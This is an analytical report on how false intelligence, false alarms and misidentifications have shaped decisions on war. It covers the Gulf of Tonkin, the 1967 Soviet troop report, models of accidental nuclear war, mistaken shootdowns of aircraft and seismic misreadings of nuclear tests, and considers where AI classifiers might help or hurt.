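Another intercept seemed conclusive to officials in Washington, who read it as a North Vietnamese report on the night's battle. It appears to have dealt with the first attack or its aftermath. Radar, sonar and intercepted messages provided very little independent confirmation, though officials believed that each had detected the same attack. The first intercept had shaped how the crews understood their instruments, and the crews' reports then shaped how analysts understood the later intercept.

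NSA historians and officials have argued about who was to blame. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Robert Hanyok concluded that there was no attack and that the way the intercepts were presented denied Johnson's officials a "complete and objective narrative". In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director disputed some of this but accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that there was no attack. Hanyok defended his original article in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). If he is right about the presentation, better sensors would not have fixed the problem, because the distortion arose when people chose what to pass on.

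Johnson also had reasons to believe the report. Congress responded to it with the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Hanyok describes as the free hand that Johnson "had wanted" for intervention in Southeast Asia. Officials had drafted a similar resolution months earlier. But Johnson had not bombed North Vietnam after the real attack of 2 August. The false report therefore probably changed when the bombing began, and it made Congress much easier to persuade. It is less likely to have decided whether the United States would fight, since another incident could easily have served the same purpose.

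### The Soviet troop report of May 1967

In the second week of May 1967, the Soviet Union told Syria, and apparently Egypt, that Israel was massing large forces near the Syrian border. The report was false, and the Israeli research institute INSS (2018) calls it a major step towards war. Moscow delivered it to Egypt at least three times, including through Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry, according to the Wilson Center's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*. An official in Cairo could have mistaken these repeated reports from Moscow for independent confirmation.

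The claim was believable because Israel and Syria had recently fought along the border, and Israeli officials had publicly threatened to bring down the Syrian government. Egypt's chief of staff flew to Syria to check and found no build-up, and The Washington Times (2007) mentions contradictory reports from Egypt's own intelligence services. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent troops into the Sinai anyway, had United Nations peacekeepers leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June.

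Historians still disagree about what Moscow intended. Ginor (2003), in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, argues that the report was deliberate disinformation, meant to draw Egypt into provoking an Israeli strike. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* argues instead that Moscow had no intention of starting a war. A separate Wilson Center publication sets out another interpretation, in which the Soviet government wanted to deter an Israeli attack on Syria and Nasser went further than it expected. If Ginor is right, only Egypt misread the situation, because Moscow deceived it, but on the other accounts Soviet intelligence may have made the first mistake.

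How much Nasser wanted a war is unclear. Much of the Egyptian army was tied down in Yemen, which INSS reports led the head of Israeli military intelligence to doubt that Egypt would seek another war. However, Brands writes that Egyptian leaders were "hardly blind" to the danger when they mobilised and closed the straits. Both can be true if Nasser wanted a show of strength and accepted some risk of war to get it.

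The case also shows why correcting a misreading may come too late. Egypt had sent troops into the Sinai because of a false report that Israeli troops were on the Syrian border, and Israel did not need to misread anything to feel threatened by that deployment. By then, proof that the report was false would have removed Egypt's reason for sending the troops, but they would still have been in the Sinai.

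In both 1964 and 1967, people on the spot doubted the report before leaders made the main decisions, but the leaders had other reasons to act and went ahead. These cases don't show how often false reports lead to fighting. Historians study them, like the weapons claims before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because fighting followed, and nobody keeps a list of the false reports that officials dropped.

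### Models of accidental nuclear war

For nuclear war there are no cases to count, so modellers divide the path to war into steps and estimate each one. In its simplest form the calculation is:

yearly rate of war = false alarms a year × chance that an alarm survives checking × chance that leaders then launch

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) argued in *Accidental Nuclear War* that in a serious crisis both superpowers would expect to launch on warning, because short missile flight times would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack. Using NORAD's data, they concluded that the chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis was about 50%. This estimate assumes that a long crisis is already under way, and leaders might still refuse to launch, so it is not the yearly probability of nuclear war.

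In the 1985 thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey because it counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed automatic retaliation if officers took too long to resolve one. The rise in such conferences did not necessarily mean more danger. Marsh attributed it to new sensors that were more sensitive and needed testing, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' rules for calling a conference.

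In Marsh's results, accidental war could come after about one year if a president were willing to launch on a single sensor's warning, because serious false alarms had occurred about once a year. The expected wait rose to at least 19,467 years if two kinds of sensor had to be wrong within 27 minutes of each other. But Marsh assumed that the two errors were independent. If 1% of false alarms appeared on both sensors for a shared reason, such a double alarm would occur about once a century.

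The most detailed public model is by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They define inadvertent war as a launch by a country that wrongly believes it is under attack. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. It has separate branches for calm periods and crises, and includes nuclear terrorism that one side mistakes for an attack by the other. They drew each input at random from a range 10,000 times to see how uncertain the result was. The article's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives several of the main inputs.

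| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a US–Russia crisis begins in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences about possible threats, per country | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences, per country | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
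| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false warning in calm times | Average of one in three | One case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket, with no launch |
| Chance that leaders launch on one in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | No cases |

The average result was a 2% annual chance of inadvertent war, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never launch in calm times lowered the average to 1% and the median to 0.3%. With these inputs, the two countries spend an average of about half a day a year in crisis, but crises account for about half of the total risk.

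The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch in response to a false warning. Barrett and colleagues had no crisis cases to estimate it from, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. That is a fair way to represent ignorance, but it means their model has leaders launching, on average, on half of the serious false warnings they receive in a crisis. Someone who thought the true figure was one in a thousand would get a crisis risk several hundred times smaller, and there would be no way to tell from the data which figure was right.

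The number of past alarms also has little effect on the model's calm-period estimate. For a step that has never failed in n trials, the model's formula gives an average failure chance of 1 in n + 2. Two countries averaging about 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year between them would have had about 63 over the model's 37 years, so the next one would have about a 1 in 65 chance of going further. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the one-in-three chance of launch gives about 0.9% a year, which is roughly the calm-period half of the full result. Halving the number of conferences throughout would hardly change the answer, because fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that checking works. The calm-period estimate therefore depends mostly on 37 years without a war and an assumed chance of launch. Barrett and colleagues reported this effect.

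Decision time has a much larger effect. The model assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average resolution time. If the average is 3.5 minutes, 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved after 20 minutes, which is about how long American leaders would have to decide when facing land-based missiles. About 40% would remain unresolved after 3.25 minutes, the decision time for missiles from a nearby submarine. In the model, moving both countries' missile submarines away from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

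Under the same formula, AI could raise or lower the risk. If software made false alarms harder to check and doubled the average resolution time to 7 minutes, the share unresolved after 20 minutes would rise from 0.3% to between 5 and 6%. Software that helped officers find errors faster would reduce that share just as sharply. These figures are only illustrations, because Barrett and colleagues list the exponential distribution among the assumptions that need checking against data.

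Other estimates give similar answers. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years above 50%, equivalent to slightly more than 1% a year. That figure also covers deliberate escalation from crises and conventional wars. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated about 1% a year from all causes. The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and all three estimates rely heavily on the same few Cold War events. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman defends the general method, which engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight, but acknowledges significant challenges in applying it to deterrence. RAND found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

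### What years without a war can rule out

A simpler approach avoids assumptions about leaders and asks what the absence of war can rule out. Suppose every alarm has the same chance p of leading to war. The chance that n alarms all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest value that the record does not make very surprising:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

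The table applies this to NORAD's conferences from January 1979 to June 1980.

| What counts as an alarm | Number | Upper bound on the chance of war per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |
| Conferences about a possible threat | 147 | 2% |
| Routine missile display conferences | 3,703 | 0.08% |

Counting the alarm of 6 June 1980 as a fifth serious one would lower the top figure to 45%. So someone could use data from the same 18 months to claim either that a serious alarm might lead to war about half the time, or that an alarm leads to war less than once in a thousand times.

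The estimate depends on which events are counted in the denominator, and those should be events that could plausibly have led to war. Almost none of the 3,703 routine conferences could have, so including them lowers the bound without adding evidence about how leaders respond to a convincing false alarm. The four threat assessment conferences are much more relevant, but there are too few of them to show that the risk is low. Even the serious cases are hard to count. Marsh's table lists two threat assessment conferences for all of 1978, although Odom had told Brzezinski in June that there had already been three. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents, but experts disagree about how close each one came to war.

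These low figures still allow for a high risk of war. A bound of 0.08% across 3,703 conferences allows for about three wars in 18 months, and so does a bound of 2% across 147. The only evidence is that 18 months passed without a nuclear war, and dividing those months into more alarms adds no information about the yearly risk. A longer period gives a tighter bound. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war gives an upper bound of 8% a year. Their own estimate of 2% is consistent with that bound, but so are estimates of 7% and one in a million.

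Processing millions of events without incident does little to show that an AI warning system is safe if nearly all of those events were easy, because the system may still misread the rare one that resembles an attack.

### Why calm alarms may not predict a crisis

The bound also assumes that every alarm carries the same risk, but people and procedures change in a crisis. Leaders who already expect an attack will find a warning more believable, as the destroyer crews did in the Gulf of Tonkin. If five false alarms occurred in a severe crisis and all ended peacefully, the upper bound on the risk per alarm would still be 45%, and thousands of alarms from quiet years couldn't lower it.

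The rules for confirming an attack have also been looser in crises. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In calm times, intelligence pointed away from an attack, so a high-confidence false alarm required both kinds of sensor to be wrong. In a crisis, intelligence could already count as one positive indication, so a single faulty sensor could be enough. NORAD was also worried enough about saboteurs disabling its sensors to justify treating an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

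Under rules like these, an AI system with no connection to the missile sensors could contribute to a false nuclear warning. If it helped produce a mistaken intelligence assessment that an attack was likely, one malfunctioning radar could then supply the rest of the evidence needed for a warning.

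## Investigations of aircraft shot down by mistake

Models of accidental nuclear war rely on guesses about how people would respond to a convincing false warning. Air-defence crews have sometimes fired in response to such warnings, and investigators have then compared what the equipment recorded with what the crew believed. As far as the public record shows, none of these cases involved a language model or a trained classifier, though the Patriot missile system did classify targets automatically.

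### Iran Air flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the testimony of the USS Vincennes crew with the ship's data tapes, which had recorded every contact second by second.

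| | Data tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing from take-off, 13,500 feet when hit | Falling by 1,000 feet a mile |
| Identification code | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside its assigned airway | Veering off to attack |

The first mistake was over the identification code. Warships send aircraft a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically in one of several modes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Soon after the airliner took off, the Vincennes's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply and announced an F-14. The airliner had not sent it. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the supervisor had set the query equipment to listen at that range, and the setting did not follow a departing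 aircraft unless somebody moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were also carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The reply appeared once or twice and did not return.

The second mistake is harder to explain. The operator tracking aircraft reported that the plane was descending and speeding up, although the operator's console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of an attack rejects readings that do not fit. Three other people in the control room supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

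The ship's senior air-defence officer passed the report to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The officer testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching large screens that could not display altitude in real time, and was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

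Two of the senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He also argued that correcting the F-14 label would have changed little, because the aircraft would have kept its original label, "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more likely. Captain Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, against advice, because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from an attacker. He might well have waited again if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing.

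The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an operation over the 4 July weekend. The year before, the American frigate Stark had missed the threat from an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship by mistake. Commanders responded by making clear to captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting.

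Another American warship, the frigate Sides, was tracking the same airliner from about 18 miles away. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, which probably helped its crew judge the aircraft correctly.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

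Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, was not designed to identify types of aircraft. The Patriot ground-based missile system does classify what its radar tracks, and it shows operators the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units against ballistic missiles. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. One unit shot down a British Tornado that its system had identified as an anti-radiation missile, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 identified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. Fox News reported that in a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

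A system like this recognises a missile largely by how it moves, so a fast aircraft descending towards a battery can be classified as one. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. The battery's crew saw a missile symbol heading straight for them, received no friendly reply to their identification query, and had about a minute to decide.

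That query should have been the independent check. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Mode IV, the encrypted military identification mode, "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness already seen in many exercises. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars, and some had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

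The task force described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. This design makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to consider each target. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. SpaceNews summarised the finding as too much autonomy, and the task force recommended giving operators more control. That control is useful only if operators can recognise an error. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing, which acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

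As with NORAD's conferences, the error rate in the task force's figures depends on the denominator. Patriots fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of those targets were friendly. They fired at one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 coalition sorties. The task force also estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the number was two million, the rate was one in a million.

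### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US troops in Iraq in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian troops were bracing for a counterstrike, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*, but the authorities left civilian airspace open. A few hours later, a Tor-M1, a mobile air-defence unit that carries its own radar and missiles, shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

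A mobile launcher must be aligned with north before it can determine the direction of a radar contact. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved the unit about 100 metres and left it badly misaligned. The first official report put the error at 107 degrees, according to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, and the final report put it at 105, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. An airliner coming from the airport to the south-east would have seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq and the American forces there.

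The operator tried to report the contact to a coordination centre, but the message never arrived. Janes (2020) notes that the centre had cleared the Ukrainian flight for take-off four minutes earlier, so its staff might have noticed the misalignment. The operator got no answer and fired, despite a standing order not to fire without the centre's approval. Investigators did not explain why the message did not get through.

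Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, disputes how much Iran's account explains. Its investigators point out in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that a properly used Tor in good condition should let its operator distinguish a large airliner from a cruise missile. They also object that Iran has not explained how the misalignment arose and excluded most military decisions from its inquiry. The first objection is strong even if Iran's account is accurate, because a 105-degree misalignment changes where an aircraft seems to come from, but not its height, speed or size. The operator must have overlooked those readings, misinterpreted them or lacked the time or training to use them, and Iran has not published enough evidence to show which.

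### American jets lost over Kuwait and near Hormuz, 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, said the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks.

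Many observers first assumed a ground battery was responsible for the F-15E shootdown. Two days later, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed officials who blamed the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 for firing three missiles soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace (relayed in The Aviationist, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, 2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) also describes unverified video that shows the fighters close together.

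Nobody has publicly explained how the pilot could have made the same mistake three times at such short range. The identification equipment may have failed, but Western pilots who get no friendly reply are normally supposed to identify an aircraft by sight before firing. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have given the wrong instructions and the Kuwaiti pilot then saw what he expected to see, though even that seemed barely plausible. Another pilot suggested that the attack was deliberate, which Newdick finds hard to believe. Visual identification has failed before, in 1994, when two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after looking at them, killing 26 people.

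Valduga (2026) noted in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that by September, public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the three losses to friendly fire but gives no cause. The mistaken shootdown is therefore well confirmed, but there is no public evidence that AI or any other automated system contributed to it.

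In another case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM, in a preliminary assessment, blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Researchers searching official records for such events will need to use both terms.

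### Where the errors began

| Case | In the machine | In the operator | Between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | No fault found in the radar data | Reported a descent that the data did not show | Query equipment left listening at the airport; no altitude on the main screens |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classed aircraft as missiles; identification queries failed | Accepted the label | Automatic procedure and training designed for missile attacks |
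| Flight 752 | No fault established | Left the launcher misaligned; fired without permission | False direction on the display; message to the coordination centre lost |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Pilot reportedly fired three missiles | Unknown |

The crews in the first two cases made opposite mistakes. Rogers's officers would probably not have shot down the airliner if they had relied more on their instruments and less on one another, whereas the Patriot crews trusted their computer too much. Telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both crews needed to know which parts of the display were reliable. Experiments on automation bias test how well people can judge this.

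Modern software might have helped most on the Vincennes. A program that compared spoken reports with the recorded track could have warned within seconds that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe suggested a simpler version, a label on the main screen reading "ascending" or "descending". In Tehran, software would have received the same false direction as the operator, but it could still have used the airliner's height and speed. The Patriot case is the least encouraging for AI because automatic classification was part of the problem. A trained classifier might have distinguished a Tornado from a missile better than the 2003 criteria did, but only if its training examples had included friendly aircraft on such flight paths.

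In all three of the older cases, a check existed but did not work. The Vincennes's air-defence officer had the altitude on his console, the Patriot crews had an identification query, and the Tor operator had a centre to call. Rogers took an aircraft's failure to respond to warnings as a sign that it was hostile, and the Patriot crew did the same when an aircraft did not answer a query. Silence is weak evidence of hostility, because radios and transponders fail and a civilian pilot may not realise that a warship is calling.

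### Why no war followed

When the Vincennes shot down the airliner in 1988, the United States and Iran had been exchanging fire for months. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon admitted the ship had made an error but cleared its captain and crew, and that President Ronald Reagan accepted the findings. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Iranian leaders called the attack deliberate, but they were losing ground to Iraq and had little to gain from a wider war with the United States. They accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $62 million, a figure given in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

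The 2003 and March 2026 shootdowns were between allies, who had good reason to accept them as mistakes. CENTCOM thanked Kuwait's forces in the same statement that announced the loss of the three jets.

The downing of Flight 752 was the most dangerous of these cases because it came hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops. But no Americans had died in that attack, and the airliner was carrying mostly Iranians and people with ties to Iran, so neither government had a new reason to strike the other. Iran at first denied shooting down the plane. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, writes in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* that Iran had to admit it after Canada announced it. The downing led to a long dispute over evidence and accountability.

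These outcomes offer only limited reassurance, because in each case the victims' government was an ally, far away, or already at war and losing. None was a well-armed rival with forces on alert and leaders who thought the shootdown might be the start of an attack. If the Vincennes had hit a Soviet airliner during a severe crisis, Moscow might have been much slower to believe it was an accident.

### The identifications that nobody investigates

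Governments order inquiries after disasters, so when a crew correctly decides that a contact is an airliner, the decision usually goes uncounted. The judgement made aboard the Sides is public only because another ship fired at the aircraft. Near misses also become public by chance. Fogarty's team mentions that in June 1988 the frigate Halyburton challenged an airliner landing at Dubai and told its pilot to turn. The pilot obeyed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

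A collection of accident reports can show how a misidentification happens, but not how often. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through one Gulf control centre in a week of July 1988. Fogarty's report does not give how many of these flights warships examined, challenged or briefly labelled hostile, so it cannot provide an error rate. The Patriot figures are better, though "millions" of possible observations is a rough estimate.

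The same gap makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose nine out of ten mistaken shootdowns happened on days when crews had received a specific warning of attack. If such warnings were in force on 90% of all days, a shootdown would be equally likely with or without one. If they were in force on only 10% of days, a shootdown would be 81 times as likely on a day with a warning as on a day without one. Investigators can't tell which is true from accident reports alone, because the reports cover only the days when something went wrong. The same problem applies to the most familiar explanations, such as stress, short decision times and alarming intelligence, since crews in the same conditions may have made thousands of correct decisions.

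Inquiries can also push policy in opposite directions. The attack on the Stark led the Navy to emphasise early self-defence, and the Patriot shootdowns led advisers to recommend slower, more closely supervised firing. Either change may have been sensible, but each responded to one kind of error without an estimate of how often the opposite error would then occur.

Armed forces could fill part of this gap. A ship's recorders can also run on days without incidents, and exercises had revealed the weakness of Mode IV well before 2003. Investigators could take a random sample of ordinary contacts and compare the label each received with what the object turned out to be. Easy cases are a weak test of a trained classifier, so its sample would need to include many aircraft that had damaged transponders, departed late or were off their usual routes.

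## Misread evidence about nuclear programmes

The captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes to judge an approaching aircraft, whereas governments can spend years judging a suspected nuclear programme. The extra time helps less than it might, because a state that is building a bomb hides the work, and a state that isn't may still keep foreigners out of its military sites or want its enemies to think it is armed. A mistake can lead a government to attack over a programme that does not exist or to leave a real one undisturbed.

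### Harmless things that look like weapons work

Analysts rely on five main kinds of evidence, and each has innocent look-alikes.

| Source | What can suggest weapons work | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A huge excavation under a mountain | A bunker, a mine or a store |
| Seismic sensors | A tremor near a test site | A shallow earthquake, a mine blast or an aftershock of an old test |
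| Procurement records | Orders for strong, precisely made metal tubes | Parts for artillery rockets |
| Intercepts | An order to clear a site before inspectors arrive | An attempt to obey the inspectors' rules |
| Inspections | Particles of highly enriched uranium on equipment | Contamination from the equipment's previous owner |

In 2002 American analysts learned that Iraqi commanders had discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions, and they took this for concealment. The historian Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records, concluded in 2006 that the commanders were trying to comply with UN resolutions. In 2003 inspectors found uranium particles in Iran that made its enrichment programme look more advanced than it was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later largely accepted that most of the particles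 had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts.

### Where machine learning is used

The best public error rates come from seismic monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects data from stations around the world. Its software groups their detections into possible events, and analysts then check each event and reject most of them. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 58% of 587,407 automatically generated events from 2013 to 2023 failed expert review.

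The automatic software considers only the stations that detected something. Human analysts also ask which stations should have detected a real event of that size but did not. Cohen and colleagues gave classifiers this information and tested them on a year of new data, with the alarm threshold set to keep 95% of real events. A simple model without the information rejected 30% of the false events. With it, an easily explained model rejected 59%, and the best but least transparent model rejected 72%. For every 10,000 automatic events, the best model would remove about 4,200 false ones and about 210 real ones, a serious loss if one of those was a secret test. Cohen and colleagues also kept an event's location out of the final classifier's inputs, because a government could exploit a rule that treated some places as less suspicious.

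Their classifiers judge only whether a real event took place, not whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested a neural network on that second task, using recordings from the US Pacific Northwest, and it correctly identified 84% of explosions. Some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the test data. Six analysts reviewed 17 events that were labelled as explosions but that the network had confidently classed as something else at several stations. All six agreed that five were earthquakes, and they unanimously confirmed only four as explosions.

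A classifier in *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) reached 93.5% accuracy across seven classes, one of them nuclear explosions. But a classifier can be accurate overall and still perform poorly on a rare class, and nuclear tests are rare. The last announced one was North Korea's in September 2017. The data Cohen and colleagues used contain about 24,000 confirmed events a year. If a classifier mistook 1% of them for nuclear tests, it would raise some 240 false alarms a year, even though there might be no real tests in that time. Even when a classifier correctly labels an event an explosion, seismic waves alone cannot distinguish a nuclear blast from a chemical one of the same size.

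Machine learning has also played a part in a real dispute over a small tremor in North Korea on 12 May 2010. In 2017 Won-Young Kim, Paul Richards and other seismologists argued that it was an earthquake. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* later used a machine-learning tool to pick out wave arrivals and build a set of reference earthquakes and explosions, then classed the tremor as a small explosion within 2 km of the 2009 test site. The machine-learning analysis has not ended the disagreement, which is partly about how to interpret a few weak recordings.

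Nuclear safeguards are checks that material declared as civilian stays in civilian use. The IAEA has worked on software for these checks that finds relevant frames in surveillance footage, so that inspectors don't have to watch all of it. It has published little about how often such software misses something in real use. Software can also search satellite images for new construction, but few secret enrichment plants are known, so there are few examples to train it on.

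### Earthquakes mistaken for nuclear tests

An explosion pushes outward in all directions and tends to produce strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Seismologists use the ratio of the two wave types to tell explosions from earthquakes, but the ratio also varies with the local rock, and small events produce weak signals that are hard to measure.

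On 16 August 1997 seismic stations detected a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials had also noticed activity at the site that could have been preparation for a test, and within two weeks newspapers were reporting the suspicion. More careful analysis then placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the site. In November the CIA, which had consulted a panel of outside experts, announced that the tremor was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the site. Both observations had been correct, and the mistake was to connect them. The experts could not tell from the seismic data alone whether the tremor was an earthquake. Richards and Kim thought it was, partly because a smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as an aftershock would.

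A similar rumour spread much faster in 2024. A magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck northern Iran at 19:15 UTC on 5 October, when many people expected an Israeli attack. *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* (Fernando, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) traced the first claim of a nuclear test on X to 19:38. The paper found that the seismic waves matched a type of fault movement common in the region. The ratio of compressional to shear waves was fairly high, but within the range for natural earthquakes. CTBTO (2024) also identified the event as an earthquake.

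People who believed the rumour cited a recording from a station in Armenia, but the recording was of a different, local event about seven hours earlier. Others argued about the reported depth of 10 km, which was only a default value.

An automated system then made the rumour more convincing. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre monitors online searches about earthquakes, because a sudden surge often reveals an earthquake before seismometers do. When the news from Iran reached Israel, so many worried Israelis apparently searched for it that the system reported an earthquake near Tel Aviv. Some users took this second, false earthquake as a sign of a military exchange. The alert received more than 140,000 views, while the correction issued 15 minutes later received fewer than 20,000.

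Fernando and colleagues mention no government that acted on the rumour. Persian-language news outlets mostly got the story right because they asked local seismologists. But a language model summarising social media that evening would have found many posts, a seismogram and a second tremor that all seemed to support the rumour.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the north-west. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that State Department official Christopher Yeaw relied on a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded about 450 miles away in Kazakhstan. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. China called the accusation groundless.

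The American case has some independent support. NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, found the same signal coming from the Lop Nur region, with compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves. Satellite images show new tunnels and drilling at the site. China also has a motive to test, since it has conducted only 45 announced tests and is enlarging its arsenal.

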